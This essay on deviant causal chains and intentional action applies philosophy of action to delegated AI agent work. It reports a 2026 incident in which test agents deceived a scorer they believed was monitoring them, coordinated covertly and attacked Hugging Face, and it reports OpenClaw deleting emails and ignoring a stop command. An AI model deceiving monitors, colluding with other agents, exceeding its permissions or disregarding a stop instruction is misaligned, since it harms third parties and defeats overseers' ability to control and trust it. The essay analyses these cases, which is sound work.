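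The arithmetic is easy only because the example stipulates what each agent would have done otherwise. We can't generally infer that from data on how the agents behaved. *Agent-Specific Effects* therefore adds an assumption called noise monotonicity, which roughly means that if luck raises an agent's response in one situation, the same luck never lowers it in another. We can't easily tell whether a language model satisfies this assumption. In the systems that Triantafyllou and colleagues tested, much of the effect of an agent's action often passed through other agents. But a large share doesn't make a chain deviant. If the treasurer had asked her assistant to negotiate a discount, nearly all of the saving would have passed through the sales agent, as she planned.

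### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research after six days at OpenAI's offices.

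OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a test program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, or "flag", as proof. According to METR, the instructions allowed the agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the test programs cannot be broken into that way. They had not meant to set impossible tasks, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable.

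OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents could already work out their flags without using the specified flaw. They did not simply submit them, because they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. They went to great lengths to deceive this scorer. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never put such a check in place. The actual scoring depended only on the flag submitted.

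This route first left the plan inside the agents, roughly when they began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had passed the limit on means to the agents, although it had also given many of them a task that nobody could complete within that limit. A shared software service then let the agents find one another, which was a failure in a tool. Next, agents began giving each other work, in hand-offs that nobody at OpenAI had planned. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. The route reached Hugging Face only after these hand-offs.

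A judge who is asking about the July evaluation should start with its launch, though earlier events bear on what OpenAI could have known by then. OpenAI's report describes agents in training runs leaving notes for one another in May, after some of them received tasks they had no means of completing.

### What the agents' reasons were

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. It concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". This revised the account in Fortune (2026), which had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to their tasks in Hugging Face's datasets. METR also found that agents recognised the attack as outside their assignment but joined it because they expected it to help the group.

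The investigators could not establish why some agents thought Hugging Face's systems might be connected to their test programs. One researcher suggested that agents followed one another's assignments because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases, but METR's agreed remit did not include testing this. METR also could not run new experiments on the main research model, so it could not follow Ward and colleagues' recommendation to change a model's situation and see whether its behaviour changes.

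There are also reasons to be cautious about what METR did find. The transcripts were so long that METR used AI agents to read most of them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed that these readers often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that agents had falsified, though all the cases METR found were small tests. The broad account of the agents' motives is probably right, since it rests on many transcripts and on the messages the agents sent one another, but any claim about why a particular agent joined in is much less certain.

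### What OpenAI did intentionally

OpenAI intentionally ran the evaluation and switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, but it did not intentionally break into Hugging Face. Its report describes the models' actions as "unintended". One would expect a company in its position to write that, but evidence from before the attack supports it. The instructions ruled out other approaches, and OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. The attack also played no part in OpenAI's reasons for running the evaluation, since it would have had just as much reason to run it if someone had been certain to break into Hugging Face anyway.

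It is harder to establish how much OpenAI foresaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. In late June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the shared software service. It took the service offline, tried to fix the weaknesses, and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

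These facts could support a charge of carelessness, but they don't show that OpenAI intended the attack. They also fall well short of showing that it foresaw an attack on another company as virtually certain, which oblique intent would require.

OpenAI did not intend the attack, so the chain that led to it was not, strictly speaking, deviant. The way OpenAI learned from the attack is closer to a deviant chain. OpenAI ran the evaluation to find out how capable its models were at breaking into computer systems, and it got an answer when the agents broke into a real company. Its report lists the models' growing capabilities among the lessons of the incident. But OpenAI had set out to learn about those capabilities from test programs, so although it wanted the knowledge and caused itself to get it, it did not intentionally find out in this way.

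## Testing whether the result depended on the request

The treasurer's request did cause the bill to fall in version (b). If she had sent nothing, there would have been no fault and no credit. But it mattered only that she sent a request, since the figure she put in it did not affect the size of the credit.

In 1979 Christopher Peacocke proposed a solution to the problem of deviance based on this difference. He required what he called differential explanation, which means roughly that the content of an intention must explain why the behaviour took the form it did, and not just why something happened. When a woman reaches for a shelf, the height her hand reaches is a mathematical function of the height she intends. Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, groups Peacocke with other philosophers who require behaviour to respond to the content of the person's intention.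 John Bishop calls this property sensitivity, as in *Sensitive and insensitive responses to deviant action* (1987). To test for it, one imagines that the person had intended something slightly different and works out whether the behaviour would have changed to match.

The climber fails this test. Suppose he had intended to count to ten before letting go, or to let go with his left hand first. The thought would have unnerved him just as much, and his hands would have opened in the same way at the same moment. The gunman fails it too. If he had meant only to wound the man in the leg, the noise would still have stampeded the pigs and the man would still have died.

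In *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, McDonnell explains the climber's case with Stephen Yablo's idea that a cause should be described using only the details that made a difference. Yablo imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a scarlet triangle, saying that the scarlet caused the peck is misleading, because crimson would have worked as well. Similarly, the thought of deliberately harming someone unnerved the climber, and the details about ropes and grip made no difference. It was a fluke that a thought about loosening his hold caused him to loosen it.

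If a cause had to be described in this way to be real, hemlock would not have caused Socrates' death, since many other poisons would also have killed him. McDonnell replies that a causal theory of action does not need this restriction. It can accept that the climber's thought caused the fall and still require a closer fit between thought and outcome before calling the outcome an action. The same reply works for version (b), where the request clearly lowered the bill.

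### The same request with three targets

Suppose the treasurer had named a different figure and everything else about the day had stayed the same.

| Target in the request | Bill in version (a) | Bill in version (b) |
|---|---|---|
| under $2,500 | $2,400 | $1,900 |
| under $2,000 | $1,900 | $1,900 |
| under $1,500 | $1,450 | $1,900 |

In version (a), the worker closes idle servers until the bill is below the target, so it closes more of them when the target is lower. In version (b), the hosting company pays a flat $1,100 for any fault, so the bill is $1,900 whatever target she sets.

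Counting how often the bill met the target would hide much of this difference, because $1,900 is under both $2,500 and $2,000. A bigger change to the request makes the difference clearer. If the treasurer had asked for an extra server to handle the December appeal, the worker would have sent another malformed request and the company would have paid the same credit. Her bill would have gone down even though an extra server should have raised it.

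Version (b) is therefore deviant. The treasurer intended to get the bill under $2,000 and her request caused that, but she would have got the same bill if she had intended something quite different. She can say that the bill fell because she asked, but not that she brought it down on purpose.

Some defenders of sensitivity would not apply it this far from the person's body. Schlosser requires basic actions to happen because of the content of an intention, but requires later events only to match what the person intended. Bishop also handles the later links by comparing them with the person's plan. Version (b) fails that comparison too, but the comparison depends on how much detail someone reads into the plan. In principle, one can measure how the bill changes with the target, which is a good reason to extend the sensitivity test to chains of software.

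### Running the test on a real chain

An investigator could copy the charity's account into a test environment, simulate the hosting company, and send the request many times with each of several figures. Nothing else in the request should change, because an extra sentence may give the model new information, as in Ward and colleagues' test of GPT-4. The changes to the figure should also be small, because with a target of $500 the worker might delete the donor archive instead of looking for idle servers, which would test a different route.

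Keeping the route the same is harder. If the investigator reruns version (b), the worker may write its request correctly this time and close the idle servers. The bills would then come to $2,400, $1,900 and $1,450, and version (b) would appear to pass, but only because the rerun had turned it into version (a). To test version (b) itself, the investigator has to keep the worker's formatting error and change only what the request was for.

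An investigator can also keep too much the same. If the investigator fixes which servers the worker closes, even version (a) produces a bill of $1,900 every time. The investigator should let each intermediary's message change with the message it receives, but keep the way it turns incoming messages into outgoing ones as it was on the day, including any mistakes.

Lucky circumstances should stay fixed as well. Magill quotes Peacocke's example of a substance that is in someone's brain only by chance and keeps nerve signals from getting scrambled. Without it, the person's movements would not match their intentions. Peacocke holds that the person still moves intentionally while the substance is present. Similarly, version (a) would not be deviant just because the hosting company's website happened to be working that day after a week of outages.

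### How hand-offs remove sensitivity

The treasurer's target $t$ reaches the bill $b$ through several steps. If $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ stand for what the assistant, the planning agent and the worker do with what they receive, and $h$ for the hosting company's billing, then

$$b = h(g_3(g_2(g_1(t)))).$$

If any of these steps gives the same output for all three targets, the later steps can't restore the difference unless they have some other access to the original request. Suppose the assistant tells the planning agent only to "reduce hosting costs", and the worker closes some servers and the bill happens to come to $1,900. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the worker's part of the log looks the same as in version (a). But the bill would have been $1,900 for any target, as in version (b). The treasurer lowered the bill intentionally, since her wish to save money guided what the worker did, but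 it was luck that the bill came in under $2,000.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured how text changes as language models pass it along. They took 150 short documents from each of three collections, covering books, film scripts and BBC news. A model translated each document from English into another language and back 100 times. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, split the results into single claims and checked them against the original.

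Accuracy fell in every language, slowest through French and fastest through Thai. On the news articles, the average gradient of the accuracy score was −0.004 through French and −0.018 through Thai for Llama-3.1-8B, and −0.007 and −0.038 for Mistral-7B. For both models, accuracy fell about five times as fast through Thai as through French. Combining the two models in one chain made the result slightly worse in French, but in Thai the result was better than Mistral alone and worse than Llama alone. Mohamed and colleagues also found that stricter prompts and less random output reduced the damage, but nothing eliminated it.

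In one of their examples, a number stayed the same while its meaning changed. The original news item reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a £50,000 car. After ten rounds, the 50,000 had become a $50,000 fine imposed on a bus. After 100 rounds, it was compensation paid to a small car.

If the same thing happened to the treasurer's request, "bring the bill under $2,000" might become "cut the bill by $2,000". The bill would fall to $1,000, which is under her target, so she might not notice the mistake. But a target of $2,500 would lead to a bill of $500, and a target of $1,500 to a bill of $1,500. The bill would fall as her target rose, so a test for sensitivity has to check that the result changes to match the request, not merely that it changes.

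These experiments are weak evidence of how often agents at work lose an instruction. The models were small, most requests pass through a few hand-offs rather than a hundred, and translating a news story is different from delegating a task. The accuracy score also detects altered claims better than missing ones, because it checks the claims that appear in the new text. A limit that an agent left out would not lower it. Even so, the lorry story had begun to change by the second round, when the load of slabs had become a single slab and the car was damaged rather than written off.

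### The instruction that OpenClaw lost

An agent can lose an instruction even when it works alone. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had been using an AI agent called OpenClaw to sort a test inbox. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, this had worked well for weeks. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails, and carried on when she told it to stop.

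Yue's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), is that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. An agent can work with only so much text at a time, so when the record of a task grows too long, the software replaces it with a shorter version. That version left out her instruction to wait, much as if one agent had delegated the task to another without passing the instruction on.

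If she is right, what happened to her emails no longer depended on whether she had asked for suggestions or for deletions. The agent still acted on other parts of the task, since one of its commands spared emails on a "keep list". The deletion was not a deviant chain, because Yue didn't intend it. But if she would have approved every deletion, her inbox would have ended up exactly as she wanted. She still wouldn't have cleared it intentionally, because the agent would have deleted the same emails even if she had wanted to keep them all.

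The explanation is Yue's own, and she had doubts about it. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she responds to a suggestion that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, saying that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. On either account, the test inbox gave her false confidence. A rerun has to be as long as the original task, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, and an investigator who varied her request there would have found that the agent followed it every time.

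Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that the software should have treated Yue's limit as durable, and describes a proposal from Google DeepMind for doing so. At each boundary in an agent's plan, the system would specify what the agent may do, deriving these permissions from the task above it. If Yue's agent had lacked permission to delete, what it remembered would not have mattered. The proposal would work only if someone had stated the limit and the system derived the permissions correctly.

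### Results that depend on only part of the request

A result can be sensitive to one part of an intention and not to another. Torbjörn Tännsjö objects to Schlosser that many movements of his own legs when he kicks a ball do not respond to the content of his wish to kick it. Schlosser replies that the intention has to guide the kick as a whole but need not guide each part of it. A footballer who intends to curve a free kick like David Beckham adjusts her movement in ways she wouldn't if she only meant to kick the ball. That is enough for her intention to guide the kick, even though no amount of practice guarantees that the ball will curve. Likewise, the order in which the worker closes the servers need not depend on the treasurer's request, because the treasurer had no intention about the order.

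Sometimes it is hard to decide which intention to vary. Magill discusses a case of Peacocke's in which a servant plans on Monday to break his master's vase on Wednesday. He knows that when he picks it up he will get nervous and drop it, and he is counting on that. By Wednesday he has forgotten this part of the plan and intends to smash the vase in the ordinary way, but he gets nervous and drops it. Peacocke concludes that the servant dropped it intentionally relative to Monday's intention but not relative to Wednesday's. Magill disagrees, arguing that the servant intended his grip to fail but that its failure was not an action.

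The treasurer's case could have the same structure. If she had learned that any malformed request earns a $1,100 credit, and had started the worker for that reason, the fault would have been part of her plan. The figure in her message would have been a pretence, so it would no longer matter that the bill did not depend on it.

### Results that cannot vary

Suppose the hosting company sells only two plans, at $3,000 and $1,900, and the worker switches the charity to the cheaper one. If the worker would make the same switch for any of the three targets because there is no cheaper plan, the bills are the same as in version (b). Yet the treasurer has clearly lowered the bill on purpose. A worker that always closed every idle server would also produce the same bill each time, and nothing would have gone wrong.

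One reply is to vary a different part of the request. If the treasurer had asked for an extra server, a worker choosing between two plans would have kept the expensive one, whereas the fault in version (b) would still have cut the bill to $1,900. Even when a result has no degrees, such as cancelling a contract, one can ask what would have happened if she had named another contract or a later date. But the alternative has to be a request for something else. If sending no request counted as an alternative, version (b) would pass too, and the test would show only that the request was a cause.

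A bystander who does nothing can also remove the variation. Suppose the charity's chair reads the treasurer's outgoing messages and would have changed any target other than $2,000 to that amount. The treasurer writes $2,000, so the chair does nothing and version (a) goes ahead as before. The bill would now have been $1,900 whatever target the treasurer had chosen. Peacocke's formulation works better here than a test that imagines a different intention, because it concerns what explains the actual bill, and the chair played no part in that. The other test gives the same answer if it also assumes that the chair does not intervene.

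### Deviant chains that pass the test

Robert Shope criticised Peacocke's solution and a related one by David Lewis, and offered a general analysis of non-deviance instead. He meant it to cover perception and causal powers as well as action, and to deal with cases like the lucky pencil slip of Mele's student. That case shows why sensitivity may not be enough. The student copies whatever he has circled, so what he writes depends on his intention in the right way, but he still gets the answer right by luck.

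Peacocke's case, in which a neurophysiologist reads someone's intentions and produces the matching movements, also passes the test. So does version (d), because the hosting company's sales agent grants whatever discount the treasurer's target requires.

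## Testing for control and luck

Cases like that of Mele's student raise the question of how much luck an intentional action can involve. Philosophers have debated this since 1978 using a puzzle called Butler's problem. In a version by Leo Katz, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Bang!* (2010), Brown hopes to throw a six with a die, and he does. He also loads a six-chambered revolver with a single cartridge, spins the cylinder, and shoots his enemy Smith dead. Brown wanted both results, and each had one chance in six, yet we would say that he killed Smith intentionally but not that he threw the six intentionally.

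E. J. Lowe argued that the two cases are so alike that our verdicts about them are paradoxical. In *Killing People Intentionally, by Chance*, Davies defends the verdicts by comparing an ordinary dice game with a form of Russian roulette, in which a player spins the barrel, aims at the opponent and wins if the bullet hits. The comparison shows that how lucky the result sounds depends on how we describe it. "Getting the loaded chamber" sounds just as lucky as "getting a six", but "killing the opponent" does not.

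The most likely explanation is that moral considerations affect whether people call an action intentional. Nadelhoffer (2004), in *The Butler problem revisited*, points to growing evidence for this effect. We can test it by swapping the stakes in Butler's cases. Suppose the revolver is a fairground toy that rings a bell when the loaded chamber comes up, and the die sets off a bomb under Smith's chair when it lands on six. Now it sounds natural to say that Brown killed Smith intentionally with the die but rang the bell by luck.

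If that is right, the puzzle gives no reason to think that Brown controlled the revolver any better than the die. The treasurer's case calls for similar caution, because losing a donor archive is worse than receiving an unearned credit, and people may be readier to call the loss intentional even if she had no more control over it. Quillien, in *Luck and Intentional Action*, proposes that people call an action intentional when the person's desire was a strong cause of the outcome, and that they see desire as a weak cause when the outcome is left to chance. That would explain why people are reluctant to call the result of the die roll intentional, but it doesn't by itself explain why they treat the killing differently, since the odds were the same.

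### Reliable luck

Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, considers Mele and Moser's 1994 analysis of intentional action the most detailed one available. On their analysis, a person brings about a result intentionally only if she follows a plan that is a reliable way to get it, and the plan is reliable because she has reliable control over whether she succeeds. The result must also come about roughly as her evidence led her to expect, or through a reliable skill of hers.

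Mele and Moser support these requirements with examples. In one, Ann hands out admission slips at a concert hall without looking, taking red ones for women from one pocket and blue ones for men from the other. One slip in the blue pocket is white litmus paper, which turns blue only when Harry's hand touches it. Harry ends up with a blue slip, as Ann intended, but not in the way her evidence indicated. In another, Mike wins $20 unless he throws two sixes with a pair of dice, and he throws a seven. Although his chance of winning was 35 in 36, Mele and Moser deny that he avoided the double six intentionally, because he had no control over which sides landed face up. They call this kind of success statistically reliable luck.

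Shepherd thinks Ann's problem is really one of control, since misleading evidence leads to bad plans and bad plans succeed less often. But he rejects the verdict on Mike. He compares Mike with Nash, a basketball player who makes 92% of his free throws. Nash can sometimes improve his odds by taking a breath or concentrating harder, but even when he does everything he can, he occasionally misses. Shepherd concludes that reliability is the most we can ask for, and that it would be arbitrary to deny Mike what we grant Nash. (He also puts Mike's chance of winning at about 92%, but it is 35 in 36, or about 97%.) He also cites Joshua Gert's argument that a person can do something intentionally without being able to change the odds. Someone who triggers a device with a fixed 92% chance of killing a victim, and does kill the victim, has obviously killed intentionally.

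Shepherd admits that his view of Mike is unintuitive. For delegated work, though, he seems to be right that people can act through processes they cannot influence after starting them. The treasurer cannot influence the worker's tool calls, just as Mike cannot influence his dice in the air. But she can improve her odds beforehand by writing a clearer request or choosing a better assistant, which makes her position closer to Nash's than to Mike's.

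### Control as success that can be repeated

Shepherd bases his own account on the idea that we stop calling a success lucky when the person can repeatedly achieve it. In one example, Frankie, a hopeless batter, shuts his eyes, swings hard, and hits the home run he intended to hit. To measure his control, we keep his intention the same and vary the circumstances a little. The ball might arrive one mile per hour faster or an inch lower, or his muscles might be slightly more tired. Frankie misses in nearly all of these cases, so he had almost no control over hitting a home run.

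The degree of control a person has is the proportion of cases in which they succeed:

$$\text{control} = \frac{\text{cases in } C \text{ where the behaviour matches the plan to level } L}{\text{all cases in } C}$$

The level $L$ sets how closely the behaviour has to match the plan. In Shepherd's example, Bill throws 100 darts at a bullseye. He hits it 11 times, lands within one inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so his control is 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82 depending on how accurate he needs to be. The set of circumstances $C$ must be "well selected", which means it is large enough that adding more cases would make little difference, and whoever selects it has specified what stays fixed and what varies.

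A person can have control without using it on a particular occasion, since even a skilled player can succeed by a fluke. Shepherd therefore adds three conditions for non-deviant causation. The plan must be among the causes of the behaviour. The level of success must be within the normal range for this person in similar circumstances. And the success must come about by a causal path that leads to that level of success often enough when taken in such circumstances.

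The gunman fails the last condition. If we vary the wind, the position of the pigs and the direction they run, a shot that misses widely will hardly ever kill anyone. The climber usually fails it as well, because an unnerved man might just as easily freeze and grip the rope harder.

Bishop's test for sensitivity varies the intention, while Shepherd's test keeps the plan the same and varies the circumstances. Shepherd's approach helps with actions that a person can perform in only one way. Erasmus Mayr imagines a man who can wiggle his ears but cannot wiggle them faster, slower or one at a time. A second man cannot wiggle his ears at all, but when he intends to, the intention happens to make them twitch. In both cases the ears would have stayed still without the intention, and no finer change in the intention would have changed the movement, so it is hard to tell the two men apart with a test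 for sensitivity. But if both try again tomorrow, only the first is likely to succeed.

Shepherd wrote about individual agents, but his account doesn't depend on how a human brain works. He criticises Wayne Wu for explaining control by how intention directs attention, because attention can go astray too and actions are too varied to share one mechanism. On Shepherd's account, control depends on how often a path leads to success, and we can apply that test to a path through software.

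### Easy, rare and strange successes

Some successes look like flukes but pass Shepherd's test. He imagines an angel balanced on the head of a pin whose intentions produce completely random movements. Whenever the angel tries to fall, it succeeds, because any movement will tip it off the pin. Shepherd accepts that the fall is non-deviant, because the angel's plan is only to cause itself to fall, and some plans are easy to carry out.

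Shepherd gives a different reply about a climber whose grip is so loose that any tremor would release the rope. If this climber planned to let go in a certain way, a nervous slip does not match the plan. This reply works only if the plan is fairly detailed. But if he plans simply to let go, and nerves always loosen his grip when he thinks about dropping someone, he will succeed every time in the same way. Shepherd's conditions seem to count this as non-deviant, though he no more let go on purpose than Davidson's climber did. The test therefore cannot be a complete analysis, because an involuntary reaction can be perfectly reliable.

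Rare successes raise the opposite worry. If someone's plan works only 4% of the time, success is abnormal by definition. Shepherd replies that if the successes and failures came about in the same way, the successes are no more deviant than the failures. The person did what they could and then needed some luck. This is sensible, but hard to reconcile with his requirement that the path lead to success often enough. The reply also implies that the die and the revolver in Butler's problem are alike, since Brown's successful throw and his successful shot each came about in the same way as the five failures he could expect. That fits the moral explanation of why we judge them differently.

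A strange success follows an odd but dependable causal path. Shepherd's example is a basketball player whose shots always bounce several times on the rim and usually drop in. He counts these shots as non-deviant too, because what surprises an onlooker may be normal for the player.

If the worker in the treasurer's version (b) always sent malformed requests, and each one caused a fault that earned a credit, the bill would fall reliably. The case would still fail the sensitivity test, and the treasurer's plan would still not include the fault. Unlike the angel, whose plan was satisfied by any movement at all, the treasurer planned for somebody to find a saving. We could then detect her lack of intentional control over the route by comparing it with her plan, but not from the success rate.

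Shepherd also allows for partial deviance, where one link in an otherwise controlled process goes right by luck. He expects that an action can involve some deviance and still be intentional, but leaves open how much. If the worker shuts down nine idle servers properly and a power cut disconnects the tenth, the treasurer has still lowered her bill on purpose.

### Choosing which circumstances count

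The result of the test depends on which circumstances the investigator includes. Shepherd gives the example of Tormund, who is anxious but well rested. Tormund usually does badly when he is anxious and well when he is rested, so a success looks like a fluke if the investigator compares it with other cases in which he is anxious, but normal if the comparison is with cases in which he is rested.

Shepherd rejects both sets. To judge what happened on one occasion, an investigator has to start from that occasion and include everything about it that mattered, including both Tormund's anxiety and his rest. The investigator then works out how such circumstances tend to vary and how probable each variation is. Shepherd calls a set built this way comprehensive.

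This rules out picking a convenient feature, but the investigator still has to judge what to keep fixed. Suppose that in version (b) the hosting company had installed a bad software update that morning, which made nearly every malformed request cause a fault. If the investigator keeps the update in the reruns, the accident happens almost every time and looks dependable. If the investigator lets the update vary, the accident becomes rare. Shepherd's instruction to start from the actual occasion is a reason to keep the update. But an investigator who took that instruction to its limit would keep everything fixed, so every success would repeat and nothing would count as luck.

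So a defender of the test has to say which facts belong to the situation and which were passing accidents. Shepherd compares this to building a causal model of any complex system, where such choices are unavoidable. An investigator can at least make the choices before seeing the results, and try more than one reasonable set of them. If the verdict changes with the set used, the evidence for it is weak.

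### A hundred reruns of the treasurer's request

Suppose an investigator reruns the treasurer's original request 100 times in a test environment, this time letting the worker behave differently on each run. The bill falls below $2,000 in 62 runs.

| What the worker did | Runs | Runs with a bill under $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to close idle servers | 60 | 55 |
| Sent a malformed request | 20 | 7 |
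| Made no change | 20 | 0 |

On Shepherd's definitions, the treasurer's control over her goal of a lower bill is 62%, which counts every success that her plan helped to cause. But her plan was for her agents to find a saving, and in seven of the runs the saving came from a fault that nobody was using to save money. Those seven don't count as successes for the plan, so her control over the plan is 55%.

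Neither figure shows whether a particular success was deviant. To determine that, the investigator has to check how often each path works once the worker has taken it. The worker tried to close idle servers in 60 runs and succeeded in 55 (92%). It made a malformed request in 20 runs, and only 7 (35%) led to a credit, because the hosting company usually rejected the request. If a treasurer's bill fell because the worker closed idle servers, the reduction came about by a dependable path, even though her request as a whole fails in 38 runs out of 100.

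The 35% is harder to interpret because nobody has established how high a rate is high enough. The figure also depends on how the investigator describes the path. "A malformed request that causes a fault" led to a credit every time, but that narrow description already includes the accident. Counting only the swings that met the ball squarely could make Frankie look skilled in much the same way.

### Long chains

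A request that passes through many agents has more chances to go wrong. If a task has ten steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time, and failures at different steps are independent, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time:

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Now suppose that a checking agent catches four failures in five, and the chain retries each step it catches once. A step can succeed at the first attempt, or fail, be caught and succeed at the second:

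$$0.95 + (0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.95) = 0.988, \qquad 0.988^{10} \approx 0.89$$

The longer chain, with the checker, gives the treasurer more control. A chain of only two steps that each succeed 75% of the time would work in 56% of cases. Length alone therefore doesn't make a chain deviant. Shepherd similarly says that a process with several steps gives a person more opportunities to fail, but he sees no reason to care how many steps there are if the control is the same.

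The calculation overstates the checker's reliability. If the assistant left the donation page out of its instructions, a checker that reads only those instructions will approve a step that takes the page down. A retry may also fail for the same reason as the first attempt. Checking adds control over the user's plan only if the checker has access to that plan.

### How consistent agents are

Most tests of AI agents report how often an agent completes a task on a single attempt. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Cao and colleagues used, introduced a stricter measure in 2024 called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all $k$ attempts at the same task.

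The two measures can differ widely. An agent that always completes the same 60% of its tasks and always fails the rest scores 60% on a single attempt, as does an agent with a 60% chance of completing any task. If the agent must succeed on eight attempts in a row, the first still scores 60%, but the second scores $0.6^8$, or less than 2%. A treasurer who gives the first agent a task it can do has control over the result, whereas with the second she relies on luck each month.

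When τ-bench appeared, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt, and it succeeded on all eight attempts for fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks. Agents have become much more capable since then, but their consistency seems to have improved more slowly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Companies have released stronger models since, so this may not hold for the best current agents.

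Repeated success is also only indirect evidence of control in Shepherd's sense. Scores for repeated success usually depend on the end state, so they can include the corrupt and accidental successes that Cao and colleagues found. In the treasurer's reruns, a pass^k score would be calculated from the 62%, not the 55%.

### Guidance without intervention

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1978 that a movement is an action if the person guides it while it is happening, whatever caused it. He describes a driver coasting downhill who is happy with the car's speed and direction, so he never brakes or turns the wheel. The car still moves under his guidance because he is ready to intervene and able to do so fairly effectively.

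In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) argues that philosophers should develop this idea instead of repairing causal theories of action. He thinks the climber and the gunman seem not to act intentionally because the climber has lost control of his grip and the gunman cannot control a herd of wild pigs. If intentional action requires control, an action is not intentional merely because the right mental state caused it.

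Some causal theorists answer by comparing the route with a more detailed plan. Di Nucci replies that someone can always construct a new accident that fits the plan. Suppose the gunman means to hit his victim in the chest and does, but a bulletproof vest stops the bullet and the impact knocks the victim onto a knife. A plan detailed enough to exclude every such accident would be too detailed for anyone to have.

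Even a perfect match between plan and outcome does not show that the agent controlled the outcome. Di Nucci imagines that Ian shoots at Jen and the bullet follows exactly the path he planned and kills her, but only because an invisible superhero grabs it halfway and steers it. Di Nucci denies that Ian killed Jen, because Ian did not control the bullet.

Mele defends the causal theory by pointing out that Frankfurt's driver is content to coast. We naturally say that he coasts because he wants to, and understand that "because" causally. Di Nucci answers that this shows only that the driver could have such a desire. The driver may intend nothing more specific than to get home, and let the car coast because coasting doesn't interfere with that. Di Nucci also appeals to Carolina Sartorio's work on omissions. On her view, a bystander who lets a child drown fails to jump in because he didn't form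 an intention to jump in, not because he formed an intention to stay out.

Di Nucci is right that control matters, but we can accept that without giving up causal theories. Shepherd's account, for example, explains control partly by how plans cause behaviour. Frankfurt's appeal to guidance has a similar problem. Suppose his driver has no idea how to steer, but if the car swerved, panic would make his arms jerk the wheel in the right direction. The car would stay on the road, but he would not be guiding it. To exclude him, Frankfurt's defenders have to say that he must be able to intervene "in the right way", the same phrase that causal theories struggle to explain.

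### Whether users guide their agents

Guidance looks promising for delegated work because it would let the treasurer lower her bill intentionally without choosing any of the steps. She would be like the driver, watching her agents and letting them continue as long as they were doing well.

Data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggest that some people supervise agents in roughly this way. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that as people gain experience, they stop approving every action and instead step in when something needs correcting.

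These figures cannot establish how many users were guiding their agents. Frankfurt's driver is in control without ever intervening, so users who rarely interrupt may be watching closely or not watching at all. Frequent approval doesn't prove guidance either, since people can approve commands they don't understand. An investigator needs to know what would have happened if the agent had gone wrong, and could test this by inserting a mistake and seeing whether the user notices it in time.

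Frankfurt requires a person to be ready to intervene and able to do so effectively. Summer Yue met the first requirement when OpenClaw began deleting her emails, but not the second, because it kept going after she told it to stop. The OpenAI staff who saw no need to stop an ExploitGym run in late June could have intervened, but they did not understand what they were seeing. A stop button gives people little guidance over events if they cannot recognise when to press it.

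Version (b) raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If the worker's malformed request causes a fault within a second, the treasurer's power to stop the worker is no help. She might still learn about the credit before the company applies it and decide not to object. She would then be accepting the credit intentionally, but that would not mean she intentionally caused the fault.

A further difficulty is that several people may be able to stop the same chain. Suppose the charity's chair also watches the agents and could halt them at any moment, but is content to let the treasurer's request go ahead. If guidance is enough for intentional action, the chair has also lowered the bill intentionally. Di Nucci considers a similar case in which Ian's shot is accurate and the superhero merely stands by. He suggests that both may guide the bullet, and so both may kill Jen intentionally. This is more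 plausible for a superhero who could easily have saved a life than for a chair who read some messages and allowed the bill to fall after the treasurer set out to lower it.

### Knowing what one is doing

Elizabeth Anscombe held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. If someone asks why you are ringing the bell and you reply "I wasn't aware I was ringing it", you were not ringing it intentionally.

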